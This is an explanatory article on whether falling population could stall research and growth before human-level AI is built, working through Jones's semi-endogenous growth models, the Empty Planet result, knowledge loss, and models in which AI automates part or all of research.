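# If human-level AI proves too hard to build: whether human research would stall, and what would follow for economic growth

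## The question and the ideas it rests on

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do any cognitive task, including research, about as well as a skilled person and at a cost that makes it worth using. Long-run economic forecasts often assume that somebody will eventually build it. A smaller body of writing considers the possibility that the problem may be so hard that humanity runs short of researchers before solving it, after which technology and incomes would stop rising. The question falls within both growth economics and the study of humanity's long-run future, and the evidence ranges from birth rates to the computing power of the brain.

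Two writers reached this question from different directions. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted humanity's possible futures into extinction, repeated collapse, a permanent plateau and a "posthuman" condition, meaning a level of technology that radically changes human life. He asked whether technical difficulty alone could cause the plateau, and thought it unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson started from falling fertility. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that innovation will "grind to a halt" as the world's population shrinks unless cheap human-level AI comes first. He expects at most a century's worth of further innovation before the halt.

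### A chain of four links

The full claim has four parts, each of which depends on the one before. In this claim, "research capacity" means the total effective effort going into discovery, including people, their skill, and the machines that help or replace them.

1. Human-level AI is very hard to build.
2. Human research capacity stops growing.
3. Technical progress therefore stalls before anyone builds human-level AI.
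4. Growth ends in a plateau.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. Suppose a town is digging a tunnel by hand through a mountain to reach a valley where it could buy power drills. The digging stands for research and the drills for human-level AI. Even if the rock is terribly hard, the town may keep growing and send more diggers every year. If the town stops growing, its two hundred diggers still clear rock every day, and if the tunnel needs thirty more years of their work, they reach the drills in thirty years. If instead the young move away and the crew dwindles, the last digger may quit with a mile to go. Even then, the work may not have stopped for good, because other families could settle in the town a century later and continue the tunnel.

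Hanson expects something like that last ending. His default future, in Overcoming Bias' *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, is an economic decline and innovation pause of several centuries, starting in about forty years. Population rises again afterwards because insular groups with many children, such as the Amish, come to make up more of it. He calls human-level AI before the pause an "off chance". Hanson therefore accepts the chain only as far as the stall, and Bostrom doubts that difficulty alone could ever cause a plateau, so neither defends all four links.

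The opening premise is also contested. AI capabilities have grown very rapidly, and the Stanford economist Charles Jones readily accepts that they will continue to do so, according to Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog that predicts only a modest effect on total growth for a decade or two. But people must still choose which hypothesis to test, as Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and the two sides dispute how long that will remain true.

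### Slowdown, stall and plateau

Much of the misunderstanding about "stagnation" comes from confusing the level of technology with its growth rate. The level is how much people know how to do, and the growth rate is the percentage by which it rises in a year. If the level rises by the same amount every year, it will keep rising forever while its growth rate falls towards zero, because each increase is a smaller percentage of the total.

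In a slowdown, technology keeps improving without limit, but at a falling percentage rate. Suppose an index of technology starts at 100 and each generation adds 50 points. The first generation gains 50 per cent, the second 33 per cent and the tenth about 9 per cent, yet the index eventually passes any number. In a plateau, technology approaches a ceiling that it never passes. If each generation adds only half as many points as the one before, starting with 50, the index approaches 200. Growth rates fall towards zero on both paths, so an economist with a few decades of declining growth figures could not tell from the decline alone which path the world was on.

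A stall means that research capacity stops growing or starts to shrink, so that the rate of technical progress heads towards zero. The result is a slowdown if capacity holds steady and a plateau if it keeps shrinking. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, works this out for models in which people are the only source of ideas. If ideas get harder to find and the population stays constant, even at a smaller size, living standards rise without bound but ever more slowly. If the population falls by a steady percentage every year, living standards level off.

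An exchange on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, concerns the same point. In *Shrinking Economies Don't Innovate*, Hanson reasoned that if the world economy shrinks to some fraction of its peak, the rate of innovation will fall to that fraction or lower, and concluded that innovation "grinds to a halt". A reader objected that this does not follow, because fewer people innovate more slowly but still innovate. The reader is right about any particular year, but Hanson supplied the missing step in a note added to the essay, which supposes that total innovation so far is proportional to the sum of all past economic activity. In an economy that shrinks exponentially, each new period adds a smaller share to that sum, and the share falls toward zero. The total therefore approaches a finite limit, as in the halving series. If the economy stops shrinking at some lower level of activity, however, the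 yearly additions stop shrinking too, and innovation continues as the reader argued.

### Why growth rests on ideas, and ideas on people

For most of history, incomes hardly grew. Between the early fourteenth and early eighteenth centuries, income per person barely changed in Britain and Sweden, even though important inventions such as the printing press came into use. Since the early nineteenth century, it has risen by around 1.5 per cent a year in both countries. *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), the background paper to the 2025 Nobel economics prize, attributes the difference to a shift from isolated discoveries to a constant flow of innovation, in which each advance builds on earlier ones.

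Growth depends on ideas, and not simply on more machines, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. Economists call this property nonrivalry, and Paul Romer received a Nobel Prize in 2018 for work that put it at the centre of growth theory. The code for a spreadsheet program, for example, has to be written only once, and then a million workers can use it at the same time. Capital accumulation, which means investing in more machines, buildings and computers, also raises incomes, but it has to be repeated for every worker. A million office workers need a million computers, and a fifth computer on the same desk adds very little.

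*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) explains why income per person depends on the amount of capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, whoever came up with them: any number of people can use the same idea at once. A company can double a factory's output by building an identical one on identical land, with the same machines and the same number of workers. Nobody has to invent the product again, since the second factory can use the first one's blueprint. Doubling the physical inputs alone therefore doubles output, and improving the blueprint as well more than doubles it.

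Ideas come from people, so more researchers make more discoveries, just as more car workers make more cars. Since income per person depends on ideas, it depends on how many people are looking for them, and its growth depends on how fast that number grows. Jones works in the tradition called semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. Computer chips are the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades from 1971, but by the end of that period each doubling took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s.

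On this theory, the number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population in the long run. But Jones attributes only about 20 per cent of American growth since 1950 to population growth, and the rest to longer schooling, a better match between people and jobs, and a rising share of the world's people working in research. These gains cannot continue indefinitely. A country can raise the share of its workers in research from 5 per cent to 10 per cent, but it cannot keep doubling it. Growth in human research capacity could therefore slow well before the population peaks, which makes the second link of the chain more plausible than birth rates alone would suggest.

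The blog Cold Takes, in a plain-language summary of Jones's argument, finds it sensible but warns that its claims follow from the leading simple models of growth and are not settled empirical science. History also gives some reason to think that growth depends on more than the number of people. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 prize, stresses that early inventors often knew that something worked but not why, so others could not easily build on it. Growth took off once science and craft began to inform each other, in a society that let new methods displace old ones. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias went further and suggested that, with much better institutional support, a population a tenth of today's size might out-innovate the present one. This is consistent with the models, since a better-organised world gets more from each researcher. But better organisation is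 another one-time gain, unless people can keep improving it indefinitely.

### Two ceilings

AI might stop improving at either of two heights, and the consequences for growth are close to opposite.

If AI stays below human level, it can help with research, but some essential tasks will always need people. Jones calls these tasks "weak links". He points out that someone with a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. The number of people therefore continues to matter, however fast the machines become. In a model by Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti (2026), growth is slower in the long run if people permanently keep a set of tasks, and explosive if all tasks are automated.

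If AI has a ceiling at human level, it can match skilled people but nobody can make it more capable than they are. Such AI would still enormously increase research capacity, because software can be copied. Bostrom's example is an "upload", a human mind scanned and run on a computer. He notes that copying an upload might take minutes or hours and that the copy would immediately have all the original's skills, whereas a human researcher takes well over twenty years to raise and train. Computing hardware would limit how many uploads could run, and the same holds for any other program that does a researcher's job.

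A world with this ceiling could have a growing research effort even as its human population shrank. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Scott Sumner draws a similar distinction between a future in which AI progress slows dramatically and one in which superintelligence proves impossible in the medium term but billions of robots with human-level intelligence do almost all the work. In the second case, the cost of each copy matters a great deal. A program that equalled a good chemist but needed its own power station would not be copied very widely. But if copies are cheap, a limit of human-level intelligence is no reason to think growth must end.

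### Three meanings of "too hard"

People who call human-level AI too hard to build may have quite different obstacles in mind, and only some of those obstacles could stall research permanently.

One kind of difficulty is a long series of steps, each of which competent people can solve. Bostrom replies that this delays success but doesn't prevent it, given enough time. That is correct for a civilisation that keeps working at a steady rate. It is less safe if research effort shrinks by a constant percentage each year, because the total future effort is then finite and may not be enough to complete all the steps.

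Another possible obstacle is a large one-time requirement for computing or knowledge. Perhaps the computation needed to build AI would cost more than any government could spend, or perhaps AI has to wait for a science of the brain that does not yet exist. If technological progress slows but continues without limit, computers will get cheaper and the world richer until somebody can probably afford the computation. If technology reaches a plateau before then, the computation may remain unaffordable.

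The hardest case is a barrier that nobody can split into steps. According to Bostrom, it would have to involve an enormously complex system, intolerant of error, that engineers could neither reach by trial and error nor assemble from separately tested parts. More researchers or centuries of work would help little, because partial success would give them nothing to build on. Only a barrier like this could keep human-level AI from a civilisation that sustained its research effort, and even then other technology could keep improving as long as there were enough people to work on it.

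## Growth models in which only people do research

How many people are needed to keep research from stalling depends on how quickly discoveries get harder and on whether the research workforce is growing, steady or shrinking. Economists combine these factors in an idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of technical progress from research capacity and the existing level of technology. In the simplest versions, machines do no research, so research capacity is the number of people doing research.

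### The idea production function

Jones uses the same function, with small changes of notation, in both of his 2022 papers:

growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it as productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. L is the number of researchers. θ (theta) converts their work into progress and covers whatever else affects how effective they are, such as how well a country runs its universities.

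λ (lambda) allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.75, doubling the workforce speeds progress up by only 68 per cent, because some of the newcomers are racing to make discoveries that others would have made anyway.

β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances, and most of the argument turns on it. If β is 1, a given team adds the same number of units to technology every year, like the index that gained 50 points a generation, and its percentage growth halves each time technology doubles. If β is 3, a doubling of technology cuts the team's percentage growth to an eighth and its yearly addition to a quarter, so even steps of equal size get harder.

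Semi-endogenous growth theory assumes that β is above zero. It is called "semi-endogenous" because progress comes from research inside the model, but the long-run rate of progress depends on population growth, which the simple model takes as given.

### Three workforces

Suppose for simplicity that λ is 1, and write g0 for today's rate of technical progress.

If the number of researchers grows at a steady rate n, technology can also grow at a steady rate. This requires the right-hand side of the equation to stay constant, so L must grow as fast as A^β. Since A^β grows β times as fast as A, technology grows at n/β. With β = 3, technology grows by 1 per cent a year if the research workforce grows by 3 per cent a year, and by a third of 1 per cent if the workforce grows by 1 per cent. Jones uses roughly this second case to show that growth in American incomes could fall from its historical 2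 per cent a year to about 0.3 per cent once the one-time gains from schooling and a rising share of researchers run out.

Policy can permanently change that rate only by changing population growth. If a government doubles the share of people who do research, progress speeds up for a while and then returns to n/β. With β = 3, technology ends up 26 per cent above its previous path, which is a large but one-time gain.

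The other two cases need one step of algebra. Multiplying both sides of the equation by A^β shows that A^β rises each year in direct proportion to the number of researchers at work. What matters for the level of technology is therefore the total amount of research that people have done, whenever they did it. Let E stand for future research, counted in years of work by a workforce of today's size. Then

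A = A0 × (1 + β·g0·E)^(1/β)

where A0 is today's technology.

If the workforce stays constant, every year adds one to E, so after t years

A(t) = A0 × (1 + β·g0·t)^(1/β)

This is a slowdown, with no ceiling.

If the workforce falls by a steady percentage η (eta) every year, the total of all future research is finite, like the halving series. It adds up to 1/η years of today's effort. A workforce that shrinks by 1 per cent a year will do 100 more years' worth of work at today's scale, however long it goes on. Technology therefore approaches a ceiling of

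A0 × (1 + β·g0/η)^(1/β)

and this is a plateau.

The table compares the three cases for β = 3, which is close to estimates for the American economy as a whole. In each case, technology starts at 1 today and initially grows by 1 per cent a year.

| Years from now | Workforce grows 3% a year | Workforce stays constant | Workforce falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
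| 1,000 | 22,000 | 3.1 | 1.59 |
| 10,000 | more than 10^43 | 6.7 | 1.59 |

The lower part of the growth column can't be taken literally, since a thousand years of growth at 3 per cent would require about ten trillion times as many researchers as today. The other two columns matter more. A constant workforce reaches 1.59 after a century and continues to rise, while a shrinking workforce approaches 1.59 but never passes it, because its total future research equals a century of work at today's level. All the future progress of the shrinking workforce equals about 46 years of growth at the current rate.

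Technology keeps advancing if the research workforce stays constant, but it plateaus if the workforce keeps shrinking. Even with a constant workforce, progress slows sharply. Technology takes 233 years to double, then nearly 1,900 years to double again, then about 15,000 years to double a third time. People living through the second doubling would hardly be able to tell it from a plateau.

### How the shrinking case bears on reaching a distant goal

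The same arithmetic shows when a shrinking workforce would fail to reach a particular invention. Suppose human-level AI becomes possible only once the overall level of technology has doubled. With β = 3, a constant workforce of today's size would take 233 years to get there. A workforce that shrank by 1 per cent a year would never get there, because all its future research would add up to only 100 years of work at today's scale. If it shrank by less than about 0.43 per cent a year, it would still succeed eventually.

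If AI needed technology only 1.5 times today's level, the constant workforce would take 79 years to reach it, and the one shrinking by 1 per cent a year would take 157. The shrinking workforce would still succeed because the total research it could do before dwindling away is more than the remaining progress requires.

This is only an illustration, because economy-wide productivity is a poor measure of how close anyone is to building AI. A society with fewer researchers could also move a larger share of them into AI, so the field could keep growing for a long time while research as a whole shrank. That growth would eventually end, because the total number of researchers limits the size of the field.

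The plateau also depends on the decline being permanent, because progress has no ceiling if the workforce stops shrinking at some lower level. Even an endless decline need not produce a plateau if it slows down enough. Suppose the workforce fell to a half of today's size after 100 years, a third after 200, a quarter after 300, and so on. It would shrink towards zero, yet its total work would grow without limit, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... has no upper bound. A plateau requires total future research to be finite, which a steady percentage decline guarantees.

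Better institutions can raise the ceiling on technology without removing it. If reforms doubled θ, so that every researcher achieved twice as much, technology in the example with a shrinking workforce would approach 1.91 times today's level instead of 1.59 times.

### Jones's Empty Planet

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones begins with a model in which output depends only on the number of people and the stock of ideas, with no machinery or land. Everyone both makes goods and discovers ideas. The population falls by a fixed percentage each year for reasons outside the model. Knowledge and living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes, an outcome Jones calls the Empty Planet.

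For his estimates, he assumes that productivity initially grows by 1 per cent a year and that population falls by 1 per cent a year. Income per person then levels off 60 to 90 per cent above today's. The lower figure is from the worked example above. The higher one comes from setting λ to 0.75 and β to 2, which fits the same historical evidence about equally well. With β = 3, his formula puts technology halfway to its ceiling after about 49 years. (The half-lives he prints, 85 to 133 years, are what the formula gives if population falls by 0.5 per cent a year.) On these assumptions, most of the remaining progress would come within a few generations.

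Jones then asks why the population would shrink and whether a society could choose otherwise. In the fuller model, people divide their time between work and raising children. They value both consumption and having descendants, but they ignore the benefit to strangers, who may become richer from a child's ideas. They therefore have fewer children than would be best for everyone, and for some parameter values the population declines.

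Jones compares people's choices with those of an imaginary planner who maximises the welfare of a family line and counts the value of children's ideas. If ideas matter enough, the planner can steer towards what Jones calls the Expanding Cosmos, in which population and living standards both grow forever. To move from the declining path to this one, society has to adopt policies, such as child subsidies, that align people's choices with the planner's.

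The outcome depends on when society changes course. Jones tracks a quantity he loosely calls knowledge per person, which is A^β divided by N^λ, where N is the population. It rises as the population falls, and the higher it is, the slower technology grows. In his example, the population declines by 0.5 per cent a year if nobody intervenes. If society changes course while productivity is still growing by 1 per cent a year, or even by 0.25 per cent, the best policy leads to the Expanding Cosmos. Once productivity growth has dropped below about 0.1 per cent, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. His equations imply that productivity growth would take roughly 240 years to fall from 1 per cent to that level.

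This is because a child's ideas are worth less when a small population already has an enormous stock of knowledge. The few ideas one more person adds hardly change anyone's income, so the planner has little reason to want more children than parents already do. The population eventually shrinks under the planner's policy too, and income per person rises by only another 31 per cent after it starts shrinking.

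In the model, this trap results from the planner's choice rather than a physical limit. The planner weighs what it takes to raise children against what their ideas would add, and no longer thinks it worthwhile to increase the population. The idea production function would still allow a tiny population to grow again and resume progress, so a society that valued large families for other reasons would not be trapped.

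In Jones's example, people in the Expanding Cosmos spend 46 per cent of their time producing and raising children, compared with one-eighth on the declining path. The population then grows by 1.16 per cent a year and incomes by 0.43 per cent. The Empty Planet is the only long-run outcome, even for the planner, if ideas contribute too little to income or if people's appetite for more consumption fades quickly enough as they get richer.

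Jones wants to show that an average of slightly more than two children per woman leads to a completely different future from an average of slightly fewer, if either lasts, even though the two look much alike to any family. He says that his results are not a forecast. AI might produce enough ideas to make up for the missing people, medicine might bring the death rate to zero, or groups with many children might come to dominate the population.

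### Better researchers in place of more researchers

Each generation of researchers could be more skilled than the last, which could offset a fall in their number. If the average researcher's skill grew by 1 per cent a year while the number of researchers fell by 1 per cent, effective research effort would stay constant and there would be no ceiling.

Jones doubts that skill can keep growing in this way. If each year of education raises a researcher's productivity by 5 per cent, twenty years make researchers much more productive than untrained people, but by a fixed amount. Their children, with the same twenty years, reach the same level. For skill to grow exponentially on a constant amount of schooling, a child whose parents had twice the skill would have to learn twice as much in every hour of class. Jones finds essentially no evidence for this. If it were true, growth would also have accelerated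 during the twentieth century, when average schooling rose greatly, but it did not.

His argument about schooling is convincing, but it doesn't settle what else might improve people's abilities. To prevent a plateau, any such improvement would have to continue for as long as the population kept falling, because a single large jump would only raise the level of the plateau.

### The rival assumption

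β is zero in Paul Romer's 1990 model and in the models that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, and Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, published soon afterwards. Economists call these "fully endogenous" growth models. In them, past ideas help researchers find new ones by just enough to make up for the easy discoveries already made, so a fixed number of researchers sustains a constant percentage growth rate forever. In the worked example, a fixed number of researchers would raise technology to 2.7 times today's level after a century and 22,000 times after a thousand years.

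The choice of theory therefore matters enormously if the workforce is constant, but surprisingly little if it shrinks. With β at zero, growth is proportional to the number of researchers, so it falls at the same rate as their number. Jones shows that living standards again level off, at about 2.7 times today's level rather than 1.6 times, if productivity initially grows by 1 per cent a year and population falls by 1 per cent. Knowledge building on itself could prevent this Empty Planet outcome only if β were below zero, so that each advance made the next percentage gain easier. A constant workforce would then produce ever faster growth, which is hard to reconcile with a century in which research effort rose greatly and growth did not speed up.

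The clearest test of the two theories is how growth responds to changes in research effort. If β is zero, a tenfold rise in the number of researchers should raise productivity growth substantially, but if β is above zero, growth can stay flat or fall even as the number of researchers rises. Jones points out that American research effort has risen considerably since the 1930s while productivity growth has been stable or declining, which is consistent with β being above zero.

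That comparison does not rule out every version of the rival theory. In later models, β is zero within each product line, but the number of lines grows with the economy. A bigger workforce then spreads across more products, so the number of researchers per product stays the same and growth stays constant even though total research effort has risen. Figures for the whole economy cannot rule this out, so testing it requires following a single technology and counting the people working on it. Growth in the transistor density of computer chips stayed steady while research effort multiplied, which is evidence against a β of zero. Similar results for crops, medicines and individual firms also count against the product-line models, although β varies widely between fields.

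If research workforces stop growing, the effect on the growth rate may provide a further test. The rate would not change if β were zero. With β = 3 and initial growth of 1 per cent, it would halve in about 33 years. With the same initial growth and β = 0.2, which is roughly Jones's figure for chips, halving would take 500 years, and for several generations nobody could distinguish the slowdown from steady growth.

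Longer history offers weaker support. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, list several patterns that fit semi-endogenous theory. Economic growth accelerated over the centuries in which better technology allowed populations to expand, and it stopped accelerating when population growth slowed in the twentieth century. The fastest sustained economic growth has also been about the same as the fastest population growth, around 3 per cent a year. They also give some weight to theories in which institutions matter more than population size, which seems right because many other things changed along with population. Comparing countries helps little, because a country can grow by using ideas from elsewhere. Singapore, for example, did not grow mainly through its own inventions. The relevant population for these theories is the whole world's, so there is only one case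 to observe.

### When a constant population is not enough

Jones's claim that a constant population keeps making progress depends on everyone having ideas as a by-product of ordinary work. In Romer's model, people instead choose between research and production, and they choose research only if it pays. An invention costs the same to develop whether it has a thousand buyers or a billion. Jones notes that if the market is too small, the incentive to do research disappears and research stops, even if the population is not shrinking. In a related model by Hiroaki Sasaki and Keisuke Hoshida, people leave the research sector as the population declines, and technological progress falls to zero. Hanson expects something similar in practice, arguing on Overcoming Bias that a shrinking economy would turn away from innovations that raise fixed costs to lower unit costs.

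This may be more of a problem for very small populations than for a world of one or two billion. Governments and universities also pay for research that no market would support. Still, it could make the number of researchers fall faster than the population.

A more basic assumption is that knowledge is never lost. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) relaxes it in a model where a fraction of existing knowledge disappears or becomes obsolete each period, so research has to replace these losses before it can add to the total. On the model's steady path, knowledge grows only if the population grows. It stays constant if the population is constant and, under the usual assumptions about returns to research, shrinks if the population shrinks.

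In the worked example, β = 3, the workforce is constant and new discoveries initially add 1 per cent a year to technology. If people also lose 0.1 per cent of knowledge each year, discoveries slow until they only replace what is lost, and technology levels off at about 2.15 times today's level. Without losses, it would rise without limit. A fixed workforce therefore avoids a plateau only if people can keep what they have learned with negligible effort.

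Jones mentions that historians know of fundamental ideas that were lost as civilisations declined. He also cites the economist Michael Kremer, who noted that technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years but thought such losses unimportant for the world as a whole. Modern societies have far better records than ancient Tasmania did, but written records don't preserve all the practical skill that goes into making a jet engine or a computer chip, and a smaller population would have fewer people to pass that skill on. Obsolescence also differs from forgetting, because society becomes no less productive when a better method replaces an old one. The loss rate that matters for a plateau could therefore be much lower than the rate at which inventions go out of date.

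Le Van and colleagues also show that growth may not settle down smoothly. If existing knowledge makes new discoveries difficult enough, a society can overshoot, fail to replace what it loses, fall back to a level where discoveries are easier, and overshoot again. They prove that such cycles can exist in a special case. They describe the parameter values in their simulations of complex dynamics as a stress test of the theory, not an estimate for any real economy.

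### Fewer people, more land

A smaller population would have more farmland, minerals and other natural resources for each person. In *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, Eden and Kuruc build a version of the semi-endogenous model that weighs this gain against the loss of innovation. The two are hard to compare, they note, because sharing resources among fewer people raises the level of income, whereas innovation affects its growth. They therefore adjust the model so that each population size leads to a particular level of productivity, which lets them compare the two effects directly.

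Kuruc (2026), in *The Environmental Benefits of Low Fertility and Population Decline are Overstated*, uses the share of world income that goes to owners of natural resources to estimate how much a smaller population would raise income per person. That share has been between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent over the past 50 years. It would be much higher if land were so scarce that people could barely feed themselves, because they would spend nearly everything on food and most of that money would go to landowners. From the actual share, Kuruc calculates that a population 1 per cent smaller would raise income per person by about 0.05 per cent. In the United States, where the share is below 1 per cent, the population would have to fall by well over a quarter to raise income per person by 1 per cent.

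At the global rate, halving the population would make people about 3.5 per cent richer through this channel. In the worked example, a workforce shrinking by 1 per cent a year halves in about 70 years. By then, technology is nearly 7 per cent below the level a constant workforce would have reached, and extra resources would make up for about half of that loss. Though the gain is small, it matters because the loss is also small over the first few decades.

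If Kuruc's ratio held forever, incomes would keep rising by 0.05 per cent a year even after technology stopped improving, because ever fewer people would share the same planet. Jones questions this by asking whether a single Robinson Crusoe with all the world's land and resources would have an extremely high income. Land cannot easily replace people, and past some point more land would be of no use to him.

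## Growth models in which machines do part or all of the research

When a population shrinks, each remaining person has more land and more machines. People can also build more machines, though they cannot make more land. Extra machines raise incomes only modestly without new technology, but some machines can do research. How far they could advance technology depends on how much of the work of research and of making machines still needs people.

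### More machines without new technology

If people stopped inventing things but kept investing, each extra machine would add less to output than the last, because no extra worker would be free to use it. Economists call this diminishing returns. In the standard growth model, where owners of machines receive about a third of all income, doubling the number of machines per worker raises output per worker by only 26 per cent. But wear rises in proportion to the number of machines. If a country invests a fifth of its output each year and a twentieth of its machines wear out, the stock stops growing once it is worth four years of output, because replacements then use up all the investment.

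Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume those rates of investment and wear, and start with capital worth 2.5 years of output. From there, an economy with no new inventions would raise output per worker by about a quarter before growth ended. If its workforce shrank by 1 per cent a year, the gain would be 41 per cent, because each remaining worker would have more equipment. A country that invested half its output would eventually double output per worker, but it would spend so much on replacing machines that people could consume no more than if it had kept investing a fifth.

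These figures assume that machines can replace people moderately well. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how much firms shift towards an input when it becomes cheaper relative to another. If machines become 10 per cent cheaper relative to wages and firms use 10 per cent more machines per worker, σ is about one, as in the standard model. If firms use only 5 per cent more, σ is about 0.5. When σ is below one, the scarce input limits output, even with unlimited machines. When σ is above one, machines can eventually sustain production without people.

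According to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in the economy as a whole is at most one today. So accumulating capital cannot replace new technology as a source of growth unless machines become much better substitutes for people.

### Research that always needs people

Suppose AI stays below human level, and machines can do nine months of the work in a ten-month research project, but a person has to do the other month. Even infinitely fast machines would only cut the project to one month, so research could go at most ten times as fast.

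That is exactly the arithmetic of σ = 0.5. The general version divides research into two groups of tasks:

R^((σ−1)/σ) = a × H^((σ−1)/σ) + b × M^((σ−1)/σ)

R is research capacity, H is the work people do on their tasks, M is the work machines do on theirs, and a and b are fixed weights. If σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the machine term shrinks to nothing as M grows without limit. Only the human term remains. In a competitive market, that term initially makes up a fraction s of the right-hand side, where s is the share of research spending that goes to the human tasks. Unlimited machines therefore reduce the right-hand side to s times its old value. Solving for R shows that research capacity can rise by a factor of at most

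s^(−σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti derive this limit for the production of goods, and the same algebra applies to research. The last column of the table shows how the gain would affect the example in which the research workforce shrinks by 1 per cent a year and technology levels off at 1.59 times today's level.

| Initial cost share of human tasks | Largest gain, σ = 0.3 | Largest gain, σ = 0.5 | Largest gain, σ = 0.75 | Ceiling on technology, σ = 0.5 |
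|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.59 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 6.7 |

With a tenfold gain, the shrinking workforce will do 1,000 years' worth of research at today's scale instead of 100. If β = 3 and progress starts at 1 per cent a year, technology then approaches (1 + 0.03 × 1,000)^(1/3), or about 3.1 times today's level. This ceiling is nearly twice the old one. Technology still has a ceiling because, once machines are abundant, research capacity is proportional to the amount of human work, which keeps falling by 1 per cent a year.

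The gain could still decide whether a society reaches a distant invention. If human-level AI required technology to double, a shrinking research workforce would fall just short even if machines doubled its output. If machines raised its output tenfold, it would reach human-level AI in about 27 years. Limited AI might therefore bring human-level AI within reach before the researchers ran out, as long as the limits on AI were temporary. If the limits were permanent, the same research would raise the level of income at which growth stopped.

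Machines can do only a finite amount of work, so actual gains fall below these limits. When human tasks account for a tenth of costs and σ is 0.5, a tenfold increase in machine work multiplies research capacity by 5.3, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by 9.2.

The limits also assume that people do not move to other research tasks when machines take over theirs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) assumes that they do. If people start out doing all the research and machines then take over nine tenths of the tasks, ten times as many people can work on each remaining task. With σ = 0.5, the largest possible gain is then 100 times instead of 10. The real limit is probably between these, because a chemist who no longer has to run instruments can spend more time choosing experiments but may not be very good at it.

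Adding more copies of a limited system does not solve the problem, because if a task is beyond the system's ability, a million copies may all fail at it. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Simple growth models treat researchers as units of effort, which implies that enough first-year computing students could do better AI research than Radford, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

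### Two ways past the limit

A higher elasticity of substitution removes the limit. If σ is exactly one, enough machines can make up for any shortage of people, although each extra machine helps less than the last. For example, if human tasks take a tenth of research spending, the number of machines needs to grow by only about 0.11 per cent a year to offset a 1 per cent annual fall in the number of researchers. If σ is above one, research can continue with no people.

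There is little evidence on σ in research. Tadepalli cites estimates of substitution between computing power and research staff that range from none to easy, and uses 0.61, the value in an existing model of AI and the economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. If human tasks account for a tenth of costs, the largest possible gain is about 37 times at 0.61 but only 2.7 times at 0.3. An error in σ alone can therefore make a forecast wrong by a factor of ten.

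Research can also escape the limit when σ is below one, if machines keep taking over tasks. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, study an economy with a fixed number of workers in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Some tasks always remain for people. The economy settles into steady growth without any other technical progress, at 2 per cent a year in their example. Each time the number of human tasks halves, twice as many workers can work on each remaining task. With σ = 0.5, growth of 2 per cent requires machines to take over only 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

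The same reasoning applies to a shrinking research workforce. With σ = 0.5, abundant machines and researchers who can change tasks, automating 0.5 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year would offset a 1 per cent annual fall in the number of researchers. Research capacity would hold steady, and the result would be a slowdown instead of a plateau. This pace is slow, but it has to continue for as long as the population falls. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automation arrives at a constant rate, and the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first.

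History supports the idea that growth depends on automating new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but had kept improving their machines at the actual rate, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Machines would have become much better at a fixed set of tasks, but the other tasks would have held back the whole economy.

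### When better AI speeds up research on AI

Machines take over new tasks only when somebody works out how they can do them, so the pace of automation depends on research. Tadepalli models a loop within AI research, in which AI does some of the work of improving AI, and holds constant the numbers of human researchers and chips. Better AI can do tasks that earlier systems could not, which Tadepalli calls capability, and can do more work per chip on tasks that AI already does, which Tadepalli calls efficiency.

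Making AI systems more efficient can't replace making them capable of more tasks, or vice versa. Efficiency gains alone leave the work held up by the tasks people still do, while gains in capability alone mean the same chips have to cover more work. For progress to keep accelerating by itself, a doubling of all the research done so far must more than double both the work the chips can do and the limit that human tasks set on research.

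Tadepalli estimates that each such doubling multiplies efficiency by about 2.1, just enough for progress to accelerate, and the human limit by about 11. Both estimates are very uncertain, and their ranges include values too low for acceleration. Progress accelerates in 49 per cent of the simulations, which draw each input at random from a plausible range. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not a probability. It does show that, on historical data, progress could easily accelerate or fail to, and that the main uncertainty is how quickly efficiency is improving.

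If either condition fails, the percentage growth rate falls but technology keeps improving without limit. This result assumes that the number of people stays constant. If it fell by a steady percentage each year, Tadepalli's equations would again lead to a plateau whenever doubling past research less than doubled the human limit.

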